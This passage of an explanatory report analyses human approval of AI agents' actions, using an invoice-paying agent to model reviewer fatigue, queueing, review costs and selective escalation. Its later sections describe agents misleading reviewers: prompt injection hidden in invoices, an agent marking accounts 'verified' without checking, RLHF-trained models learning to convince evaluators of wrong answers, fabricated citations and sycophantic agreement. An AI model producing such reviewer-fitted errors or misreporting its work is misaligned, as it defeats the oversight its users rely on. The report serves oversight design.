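The last possibility limits how far the study's result applies to other firms. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result in a post promoting the automated check. The experiment is still much better evidence than an approval rate, because it measures what reviewers do with a request they should refuse. A finance department should measure its own rate instead of using 13.6%.

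### Users who stop reviewing each action

Some people respond to repeated approval requests by turning them off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions with its agents. According to the summary published by CFA UK, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rises to more than 40% as they gain experience.

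Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works, although The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as small. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop". That may be a sensible way to supervise a program whose mistakes are easy to undo, and users who watch for trouble may notice more of it than users who answer every request.

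The rise therefore does not measure fatigue. Anthropic also notes that the default settings at the time required manual approval, so part of the rise may come from users who always wanted the agent to act more independently and changed the settings once they knew the product.

The August post reports that by the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. These choices lower s, the coverage of errors in the formula, because the dangerous action never reaches a reviewer. An approval rate doesn't count such actions, so a firm could have attentive reviewers and a believable approval rate while many actions went unseen.

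### When agents damage files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files they could access, published between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158 reports, the harm had happened. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

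User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had approved the actions automatically, often through what developers call "YOLO mode", in which the agent never asks for approval. In 31, the user saw an uninformative approval request. Six reports involved both.

In most of these 105 reports, the user had turned off the review, so the reports are poor evidence of how a tired person responds to an approval request. Zhong and colleagues argue that users turn it off because of fatigue, since the alternative is to answer hundreds of requests in a session. That is plausible, but users may also do so out of impatience or trust, and the motive isn't always clear from a public complaint about a deleted folder.

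The 31 uninformative requests are a different problem, because even a rested and careful user could have approved them. A request to run "python3 setup.py" shows the user the name of a file, but the harm may come from the code inside it. Other requests contained several commands on one long line.

Users also got little help from the agents afterward. In 68% of the cases where the reports described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. When the reports described recovery, 40% of the damage was at least partly permanent.

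The reports can't show how often human approval fails. People post about a lost hard drive but rarely about a dangerous command they refused, so the collection leaves out most cases where approval worked. Zhong and colleagues also counted causes other than user review. The model was a contributing cause in 168 reports, and the software that runs its commands was one in 218.

### Skill and awareness

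In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined what happens to people who used to control an industrial plant and now watch a computer do it. She observed that designers automate the work because they consider people unreliable, but leave operators the tasks that the designers couldn't automate, such as taking over when something unusual happens. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, and operators now get less practice.

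Bainbridge also saw a difficulty in asking a person to check a computer's decisions. If the firm uses the computer because it can weigh more information faster than a person can, the reviewer has no good way to tell whether a particular decision is right and can judge only whether it looks reasonable.

She based her argument on industrial experience and earlier research, and later experiments tested parts of it. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with an expert system that then failed. Those who had left the decisions to the system understood their situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves afterward. The experiment was too short for anyone to lose a skill, so they were slower because they had lost track of the situation.

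The evidence on how well skills last is more mixed. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) reports how 16 airline pilots performed in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. They could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even with little recent practice. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, choosing the next navigation step and recognizing a failed instrument. Approving payments depends almost entirely on this last kind of thinking.

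A more recent study from medicine suggests that such losses can appear quickly. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI, before and after the clinics introduced an AI system for finding growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the system was introduced and 22.4% after. The doctors may have come to rely on the system, but the study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

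The controller at the invoice firm probably knows which supplier always bills twice in December because she once entered those invoices herself. Her successor, who has only approved an agent's proposals, may never learn it.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these findings into a stronger claim, that overseeing an AI system wears down the abilities that oversight depends on ("oversight degrades the overseer"). A better agent leaves its overseer with less to do, so she becomes less able to step in when it fails.

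The paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiment. It makes a good case that people over-rely on automated systems and that heavy AI use can come with less critical thinking. Its evidence on agents includes a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Applying findings about people who use AI to people who oversee it requires an inference. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those people had handed over the writing. A controller who compares each invoice with its purchase order still practices an important part of her job. The study of airline pilots also found that mentally following the flight helped them retain their thinking skills, so attentive oversight may preserve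 skills that reviewers would lose through passive oversight.

Their most worrying suggestion is that approvals could create a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions. If a tired reviewer approves a confident, easily skimmed plan and the developer counts her approval as success, training may favor more such plans, which would make careful review even less likely. Each step is believable, but Mitchell and colleagues don't demonstrate the loop in any deployed agent.

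They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine's user has to judge results, while an agent's user has to foresee the consequences of the actions she authorizes, and that agents are changing faster than anyone can study how people respond. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, which is a small sign that some people learn when to step in.

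A firm has good reason to expect that a person who never does the work will become a worse judge of it, but it has no figure yet for how much worse or how soon. A direct test would follow two groups of reviewers for a year, one that only approves an agent's invoices and one that also processes some by hand, and plant the same errors for both. If the first group's catch rate fell further, that would strengthen the claim considerably.

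### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

Sometimes a company's process leaves even alert reviewers no time to judge. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the US health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". For each claim, an algorithm checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for that test or treatment. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed the refusal to pay.

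According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit fifty refusals at once, and former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. At 1.2 seconds each, the controller would get through her 10,000 invoices in three hours and twenty minutes.

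In one case, a Cigna doctor refused to cover a $350 blood test for a man whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer found the test medically necessary, seven months after the man took it.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. AIS Health's *Facing Lawsuit, Cigna Defends Claims-Review Algorithm* reports that the company also said nobody is denied care, because the review takes place after treatment. That is relevant to medical harm, but a patient can still end up with the bill, and it doesn't explain what a doctor could check in 1.2 seconds.

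PxDx, as ProPublica describes it, matched claims against a list and did not use a language model. The case also offers little evidence about fatigue, since even a fresh reviewer couldn't have read a patient's file in that time. It is more useful as a warning that a signature may not mean a review took place. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and if the reporting is right, Cigna's process produced the doctor's signature without that review.

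Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in 2023. Cigna moved to dismiss, arguing that the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). On 31 March 2025, the court allowed the case to proceed (NFP, *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, 2025).

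In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, and the court had not yet ruled on whether Cigna's reviews were lawful. One of the three remaining named plaintiffs left the case that month under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the other two to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients. The trial date was 30 November 2027, and a similar lawsuit was under way in Connecticut.

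## How approval scales with volume

Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Suppose reviewers at the invoice firm take three minutes per invoice, long enough to compare it with the purchase order and the bank details on file. The month's 10,000 invoices would take 500 hours. If each reviewer has 125 hours a month left after meetings and other duties, the firm needs four reviewers. If the agent's output doubles to 20,000 invoices, the firm needs eight. It could double the output in an afternoon by connecting the agent to another subsidiary's inbox, but hiring and training four more reviewers would take months.

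At $60 an hour for staff time, each review costs $3 and reviewing everything costs $30,000 a month. With a catch rate of 0.8, the reviewers stop 80 of the 100 wrong payments, at an average cost of $375. That is worth spending to stop a $4,200 payment to a fraudster, but not a duplicate $30 courier bill.

### Waiting for a reviewer

Four reviewers with 125 hours each have exactly the 500 hours they need, but their queue would still tend to grow. Invoices arrive unevenly, and some take far longer than three minutes. If the reviewers run out of work on a quiet morning, they can't save the idle time for a busy afternoon.

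*Queue & AI* (2026) models an organization as a queue for human attention. An AI system drafts each task using almost no human time, a person checks the draft, and the task may come back as rework if the person misses an error. The team's utilization is the human time that incoming tasks need, divided by the time the team has. Waits depend on how long tasks take and how much that varies, and they become very long as utilization approaches 100%.

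For a single reviewer, if invoices arrive at random and review times vary widely, the standard formula is:

**average wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)**

At 90% utilization (u = 0.9), an invoice that takes three minutes to review first waits an average of 3 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 27 minutes. Waits are shorter when reviewers share a queue, because an invoice waits only when all of them are busy.

| Utilization | Average wait with one reviewer | Average wait with four reviewers sharing a queue |
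|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 95% | 57 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | about 5 hours | 73 minutes |

If a team of four at 90% utilization gets 10% more invoices, utilization reaches 99% and the average wait rises from 6 minutes to 73. Waits are even longer if the agent works overnight and delivers everything at eight in the morning.

An hour's wait hardly matters for an invoice due in 30 days, but a backlog that grows every month does. If the volume doubled and the firm kept its four reviewers, the backlog would grow by 10,000 invoices each month.

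*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait for a reviewer with the time in which someone can still undo the action. If a bank can recall a payment for two hours and the alert waits three, the reviewer sees it too late to recall the payment. This test suits a person on the loop, who reviews actions after the agent takes them. At an approval gate, the action waits for the reviewer, so a slow queue costs the firm late fees and lost discounts instead. When the wait is too long, *SARC* suggests adding reviewers, escalating fewer actions, banning that type of action, or refusing requests by default.

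Reviewers can also shorten the queue by spending less time on each item, without anyone deciding they should. At 90 seconds per invoice, the same four people can get through 20,000 a month. A manager who tracks only the backlog would see no problem.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes preventing this by capping total review time, for example at 100 hours a week, and having software decide what reviewers see. The paper shows that if demand for review keeps growing at a steady rate, the share that people review must fall toward zero, or the backlog will grow without limit. Suppose the invoice firm caps review at 500 hours a month and its volume doubles every year. People would review every invoice in the first year, half in the second and a quarter in the third. The cap keeps reviewers from having to rush, but the choice of which invoices they review matters more each year.

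### What oversight costs a bank

Human oversight can cost far more than running the model. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that oversight often makes up 70–75% of the variable running costs of an agent performing a customer service task in banking. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, make up 20–25%. Halving token prices would save the bank 10–13% of the variable costs, while halving oversight would save 35–38%.

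These costs probably cover human review of only some of the work. McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review 10–20% of runs by an agent that signs up new bank customers. If people review a similar share of the service agent's runs, reviewing every run at the same cost per review would raise the agent's variable costs four- to eightfold.

The 70–75% figure excludes fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey notes that token costs are significant for demanding tasks such as writing code. It doesn't say how many banks or agents it studied. The figure is a consulting firm's estimate for one type of work and may not apply to an accounts department.

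In an example from McKinsey, an agent that signs up 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000–15,000, and one that signs up 5,000 costs $15,000–20,000. The cost per customer falls from $4–6 to $3–4 because the fixed costs are spread over more customers. The cost of review per customer falls only if each case takes less time or a smaller share of cases needs a person. McKinsey therefore advises companies to redesign workflows to reduce exceptions and simplify reviews.

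### A software company that doubled its output

The best evidence of how growing output affects review comes from programming. Developers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues usually review before merging them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

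By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the study can't establish exactly how much of this increase AI caused. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which removes the effect of company-wide changes, is an increase to about 1.5 times.

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

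| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

People still reviewed more code than before. For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 a year later. Based on the shares in the table, people reviewed about 89 of the original 100 and about 211 of the 310. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

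The delays followed the pattern queueing theory predicts. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered sooner because more pull requests skipped written human review. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass careful human review, since people weren't reviewing any faster.

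As human review declined, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly, and individual developers' share did not rise when they adopted AI. If review had been preventing many serious defects, reversals should have become more common. Developers submitted a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but they also submitted new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general.

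The merge rate fell by six points, although He and colleagues describe it as essentially flat too. The merge rate is weaker evidence than the reversal rate, because a company that reviews less strictly can merge bad code more easily. But the reversal rate misses defects nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI for safer changes, and automated reviewers may have caught some of the problems people used to catch.

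These results count against the idea that quality collapses as soon as people review less. They do not show that a finance department could cut its reviews as safely, because a bad payment is usually harder to reverse than a bad code change.

Studies of open-source software give mixed evidence on whether more AI output means less discussion of each change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and far fewer for code from automated accounts. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew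 more comments on average than those from people. All five agents' pull requests were also merged faster than people's, perhaps because they were smaller and more focused.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. The software company's experience is consistent with this, since its reviewers could presumably understand the code but had too much of it to comment as often as before.

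### When several agents interact

The workload grows further when agents pass work to each other. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the result "oversight saturation", meaning that agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow. If the invoice firm uses one agent to read invoices, another to match orders and a third to prepare payments, a reviewer may have to check three steps and the handoffs between them. The number of possible pairs of agents rises from three with three agents to 45 with ten.

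Even a reviewer with enough time may struggle to reconstruct what happened, because each agent's log records only part of it. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which four agents were organizing an event. One of them invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a convincing name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

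Someone approving each action separately could easily have allowed the agent to create that file, since an empty file looks harmless. Only someone who asked where the list came from would notice the mistake. At the invoice firm, a payment agent might likewise treat "supplier verified" as fact when another agent had only copied the phrase from an email.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load for each person, with separate limits for different levels of risk. A firm would track how old its pending requests are, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they override the agent and how many planted errors they catch. Tracking all of these is better than watching the backlog alone, because hasty approvals would show up as short review times and missed errors. If the load exceeds the limit, the firm has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.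 Each person's limit has to cover requests from all the agents, because ten teams could each send one controller a reasonable number and together overload her.

### When a review is worth its cost

A firm that can't review everything needs a way to choose what to review. A cost calculation can combine the criteria firms already use, such as a payment's size and whether it can be reversed.

A review costs c whether or not the invoice is wrong. It saves money only if the invoice is wrong, which has probability p, and the reviewer stops it, which has probability d. If the wrong payment would lose the firm L, the average saving from a review is p × L × d. The firm should therefore escalate the invoice when:

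**p × L × d > c**

In the earlier formula, p was the share of all invoices that were wrong. Here it is the chance that a particular invoice is wrong, so it can be much higher for a new supplier than for the electricity company. With p = 1%, d = 0.8 and c = $3, a review pays for itself if the loss from an error would exceed $3 / (0.01 × 0.8) = $375.

L is the amount the firm would lose, which may differ greatly from the invoice amount. If the agent pays a regular supplier's $4,200 invoice twice, the supplier will probably credit the second payment, and the firm loses perhaps $50 of staff time. At p = 1%, a review saves an average of 40 cents and isn't worth its $3 cost. If a $900 payment is going to a new bank account, the money may be unrecoverable and p might be 5%. A review then saves an average of $36.

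Wrong rejections add to the cost. If reviewers reject 2% of correct invoices and each rejection costs $20 to sort out, the average review costs about 40 cents more and the break-even loss rises from $375 to about $425.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same rule, with a perfect reviewer (d = 1), for an agent that has to decide whether to act or ask a person. If the agent can reliably estimate its own accuracy, it should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L. For a $375 loss and a $3 review, it should escalate any invoice with more than a 0.8% chance of being wrong. If the reviewer catches only 80% of errors, that threshold rises to 1% because each review prevents less loss on average.

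The rule determines which reviews are worth their cost, but a firm may not have enough staff to do them all. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a firm with a fixed number of reviews should choose the cases with the largest expected saving after the cost of review, and stop early if the rest aren't worth reviewing. If the invoice firm has staff for 1,000 reviews a month, it should rank its invoices this way and review the top 1,000. Each additional review saves less than the one before, so the first 50 hours of reviewers' time are worth much more than the last 50.

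### Irreversible losses and uncertain estimates

The rule works best for many small losses that average out over a year. The firm should be willing to pay more than the expected saving to avoid a loss that could bankrupt it, because such a loss will not average out.

Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate. Suppose the agent proposes a $5 million payment with a one-in-ten-million chance of being wrong. The average saving from a review is only 40 cents, so the rule would let the payment through. But the firm cannot know that the chance is so small. Even if the agent has made 10,000 similar payments without an error, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the review would save an average of $1,200.

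*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore adds fixed conditions. An agent must escalate if its confidence is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a set budget. A very confident agent would still have to ask before making the $5 million payment. But the guide counts sending an email as irreversible, and an agent that asks about every email could produce hundreds of requests a day. A firm can keep the number manageable by applying the irreversibility condition only to actions that could also cause a large loss.

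Ordinary estimates of p can be wrong too, often because the agent is overconfident. Suppose a firm has 1,000 invoices, each of which would lose it $500 if wrong, and each review costs $3. The agent puts the chance of error at 0.5%, so a review appears to save only $2 and the firm skips it. If the true chance is 4%, each review would have saved $16, and the firm is $13,000 worse off for skipping them all. If the agent instead reports 4% when the true chance is 0.5%, the firm reviews every invoice and wastes only $1,000.

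*Act or Escalate?* proves that a larger systematic bias in these estimates raises the expected cost. A firm should therefore compare the agent's stated confidence with its actual error rate before using that confidence to choose what people review. The invoice example also supports choosing review when in doubt, but only while reviewers have time to spare, because extra requests can tire them and lower d for everything else they check.

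### Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this trade-off with 125 actions that a programming agent might propose, such as installing software or deleting files. The set deliberately contains many hard cases, and a single person labeled every action as safe, needing approval or forbidden.

Turan then had a language model simulate three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same actions. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones.

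Such disagreement makes p hard to define, because people must agree on what counts as a wrong action before they can estimate its probability. This is less of a problem for invoices. Two accountants may differ on whether a supplier looks suspicious, but they can usually tell from the firm's records whether it has already paid an invoice.

In a separate simulation, software gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. She catches every dangerous action at first, but after a set number of reviews, her catch rate falls by two percentage points with each additional review, to a minimum of 20%. Lowering the threshold sends her more of the dangerous actions, but lowering it too far tires her and she misses more of them.

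| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, escalating 64–72% of the actions therefore lets through less danger than escalating all of them. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. Because the simulated reviewer gets worse so quickly, fewer escalations were likely to produce better results. The simulation also leaves out breaks, which could restore the reviewer's attention. Turan acknowledges that the shape of the result follows from the assumption and that a study with real reviewers is still needed.

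The percentages aren't a target for other firms either, because about two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, compared with one in a hundred invoices at the invoice firm. An agent that makes so few errors could need far fewer escalations if the software can tell which invoices are risky.

Turan also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the software escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attacker a 40% chance of getting the malicious one approved. If it escalates 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. These figures depend on the same assumed fatigue, but they show how unnecessary requests could help an attacker.

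### Reviewing a tenth or reviewing everything

Suppose the invoice firm sends reviewers only the riskiest tenth of its invoices, and these contain 70 of the 100 wrong ones, so s = 0.7. With fewer requests and more time to think, reviewers catch 90% of the errors in this batch. The firm makes 100 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) = 37 wrong payments and spends 50 hours on review. If tired staff instead review all 10,000 invoices and catch half of the errors, the firm makes 50 wrong payments and spends 500 hours.

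| What people review | s | d | Wrong payments | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-chosen tenth | 0.7 | 0.9 | 37 | 50 |
| A random tenth | 0.1 | 0.9 | 91 | 50 |
| Everything, with tired reviewers | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 500 |
| Everything, with attentive reviewers | 1 | 0.8 | 20 | 500 |

Selective review keeps its advantage even if the chosen invoices are harder and take ten minutes each instead of three. The firm still needs only about 167 hours to review them.

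Full review stops more errors than selective review if it catches more than 63% of them (0.7 × 0.9). Attentive reviewers who catch 80% leave 20 wrong payments, 17 fewer than under selective review. But the extra 450 hours cost $27,000, or about $1,590 for each additional error stopped. Full review is worth the extra cost only if those 17 payments would lose the firm more than $1,590 each on average.

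Selective review also loses its advantage if the software chooses badly. With d = 0.9, selective review stops fewer errors than the tired reviewers once s falls below about 0.56. s could fall that low if the agent starts making a new kind of mistake, or if a fraudster learns which invoices people see and keeps his own out of that group.

These counts also don't measure the size of each loss. If one of the 30 wrong invoices that selective review skips is for $300,000 and the tired reviewers would have caught it, full review could cost less overall despite letting through 13 more wrong payments. The firm should therefore choose which invoices to review by expected loss, and regularly review a random sample of the rest to find what its selection misses.

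## When the model cannot be trusted

The calculations for the invoice firm so far have treated the agent's errors as accidents. The agent misreads a number or picks the wrong purchase order for reasons unrelated to whether the controller will notice. If that is true, a firm can measure the share of errors its reviewers catch this month and expect a similar share next month.

This assumption can fail in three ways. The agent usually writes the summary that the controller reads, so a wrong payment can arrive with a convincing explanation. Developers train models partly on people's approval, which rewards answers that look right whether or not they are. An agent may also act through a route that no approval gate covers, so nobody reviews the action.

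### Accidental errors and fitted errors

When the invoice firm reviews only the riskiest tenth of its invoices, with s = 0.7 and d = 0.9, 37 of 100 accidental errors get through.

Now suppose the 100 errors are of a kind likely to pass review, because an attacker designed them that way or because the model's training favored errors that people overlook. Fewer of them would have the large amounts or low confidence scores that the selection software flags, so s might fall to 0.3. The controller would see a plausible explanation beside each error that reached her, so d might fall to 0.2. The firm would then make 100 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.2) = 94 wrong payments.

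| Errors and review | s | d | Wrong payments out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental, riskiest tenth reviewed | 0.7 | 0.9 | 37 |
| 80 accidental and 20 fitted, riskiest tenth reviewed | mixed | mixed | 48 |
| Fitted, riskiest tenth reviewed | 0.3 | 0.2 | 94 |
| Fitted, everything reviewed | 1 | 0.2 | 80 |

These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in an accounts department, but they show why more review is a poor way to stop fitted errors. Reviewing all 10,000 invoices takes far more time than reviewing a tenth of them, but stops only 14 more wrong payments.

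A controller's catch rate on accidental errors doesn't predict how well she will catch errors designed to get past her, because it is an average over a particular mix of errors. Suppose seven in eight of the agent's accidental errors are easy to see and she catches all of them, while the remaining eighth look correct and she catches only 20% of those. Her overall catch rate is 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.9. If every error becomes the kind that looks correct, her catch rate drops to 0.2, although she works as well as before. A manager who had tested her with planted duplicates and wrong totals would still have a recorded catch rate of 0.9.

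Checking a random sample of the unreviewed invoices also helps less than it did with accidental errors. With s = 0.3, the 9,000 unreviewed invoices contain 70 of the 100 errors. A 5% sample would include three or four of them on average, but with d = 0.2 the controller would usually recognize one or none. Scaling up her findings would give an average estimate of about 14 errors among the unreviewed invoices instead of 70.

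### Why a payment goes to the wrong account

Suppose the agent proposes paying a supplier's $4,200 to the wrong bank account. It may have misread a blurred digit in a scan. A fraudster may have sent an invoice containing text that instructs the agent to use a new account, an attack called prompt injection. Or the agent may have marked the account "verified" without checking it, because its training rewarded finished tasks and skipping the check was the quickest way to finish. Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues something other than what its users or developers intended.

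| Cause | Is the error fitted to the reviewer? | Does a more capable model help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do the task reliably | Mostly not, though its errors can still look plausible | Usually |
| Hostile input misleads the model | Yes, if the attacker knows what reviewers check | Only if it also resists such input |
| The model pursues something other than its instructions | Possibly, if training rewarded passing review | Not by itself, and its errors may become more convincing |

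The payment log could look identical in all three cases, but the difference matters when a firm decides what to fix. A better scanner would prevent the misread digit but would not stop the fraudster.

A firm has reason to worry about errors made to get past a reviewer even if it doesn't believe its model is scheming. Fraudsters have long written invoices to fool accounts departments, and an agent that follows whatever text it reads can pass these invoices on to the controller with a tidy summary.

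### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Developers can also produce fitted errors without meaning to. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers then train the first model to produce answers with higher predicted scores. The score is a proxy for human approval, which is itself a proxy for correctness.

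The researchers used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. They tried two training signals for the first model, one based on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments and the other on general ratings of chatbot answers. They rewarded the second model for passing two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

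They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. The evaluators had three minutes per question, the same time the invoice firm allows per invoice, and ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training | Change in catch rate |
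|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 0.59 to 0.35 |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 0.53 to 0.30 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 0.70 to 0.52 |

Overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. With the first training signal, evaluators ended up misjudging 58.5% of the answers, worse than guessing at random between the two choices.

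Fatigue or laziness among evaluators can't explain the result. They used the full three minutes for questions before and after the model's training. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

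Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether answers were correct. Those models improved at the task, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The flawed signal therefore seems to have caused the problem, and RLHF with a better signal might not cause it.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because today's commercial models are far more capable and are trained differently. Its evaluators also got more than 40% of their judgments on the questions wrong before any RLHF. An accounts department couldn't use the experiment's catch rates, but the experiment establishes that ordinary training on approval can lower a careful reviewer's catch rate without anyone intending it.

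A firm can create the same incentive without training a model. Suppose a software vendor compares two approval screens for the invoice agent. With the first, the controller catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of correct invoices, so she approves 97.2% of all invoices. With the second, she catches only 10% of errors and wrongly rejects 0.5% of correct invoices, so she approves 99.4%. A vendor that measures success by approval rate would choose the second screen, and if she reviews all 10,000 invoices, the firm would make 90 wrong payments a month instead of 20.

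### Invented citations, agreeable assistants and cheating on tests

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), a study with predictions registered in advance, tested twelve models that anyone can download on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text. Others had gone through post-training, the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%.

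Asking for citations made the post-trained models fabricate far more of them. The effect was 47.8 percentage points larger than in base models, and 41.5 points larger after Naboulsi added three more models. A separate scoring model, which used only surface features of the citations and not whether they existed, scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

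This is what we would expect if training had rewarded answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi, who works at a consultancy, concludes only that this is possible, "but not proven". Instruction-following could also explain the results, since a model asked for sources may supply them whether or not it has any. Another prediction, that post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, failed. The models were also smaller than the leading commercial ones. Still, the result is a problem for output review, because a manager who tells staff to "make the AI add its sources" may get a draft that only looks easier to verify.

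Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared accuracy with approval more directly. They created four versions of an assistant by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong or alternative answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for a version told to agree with the user.

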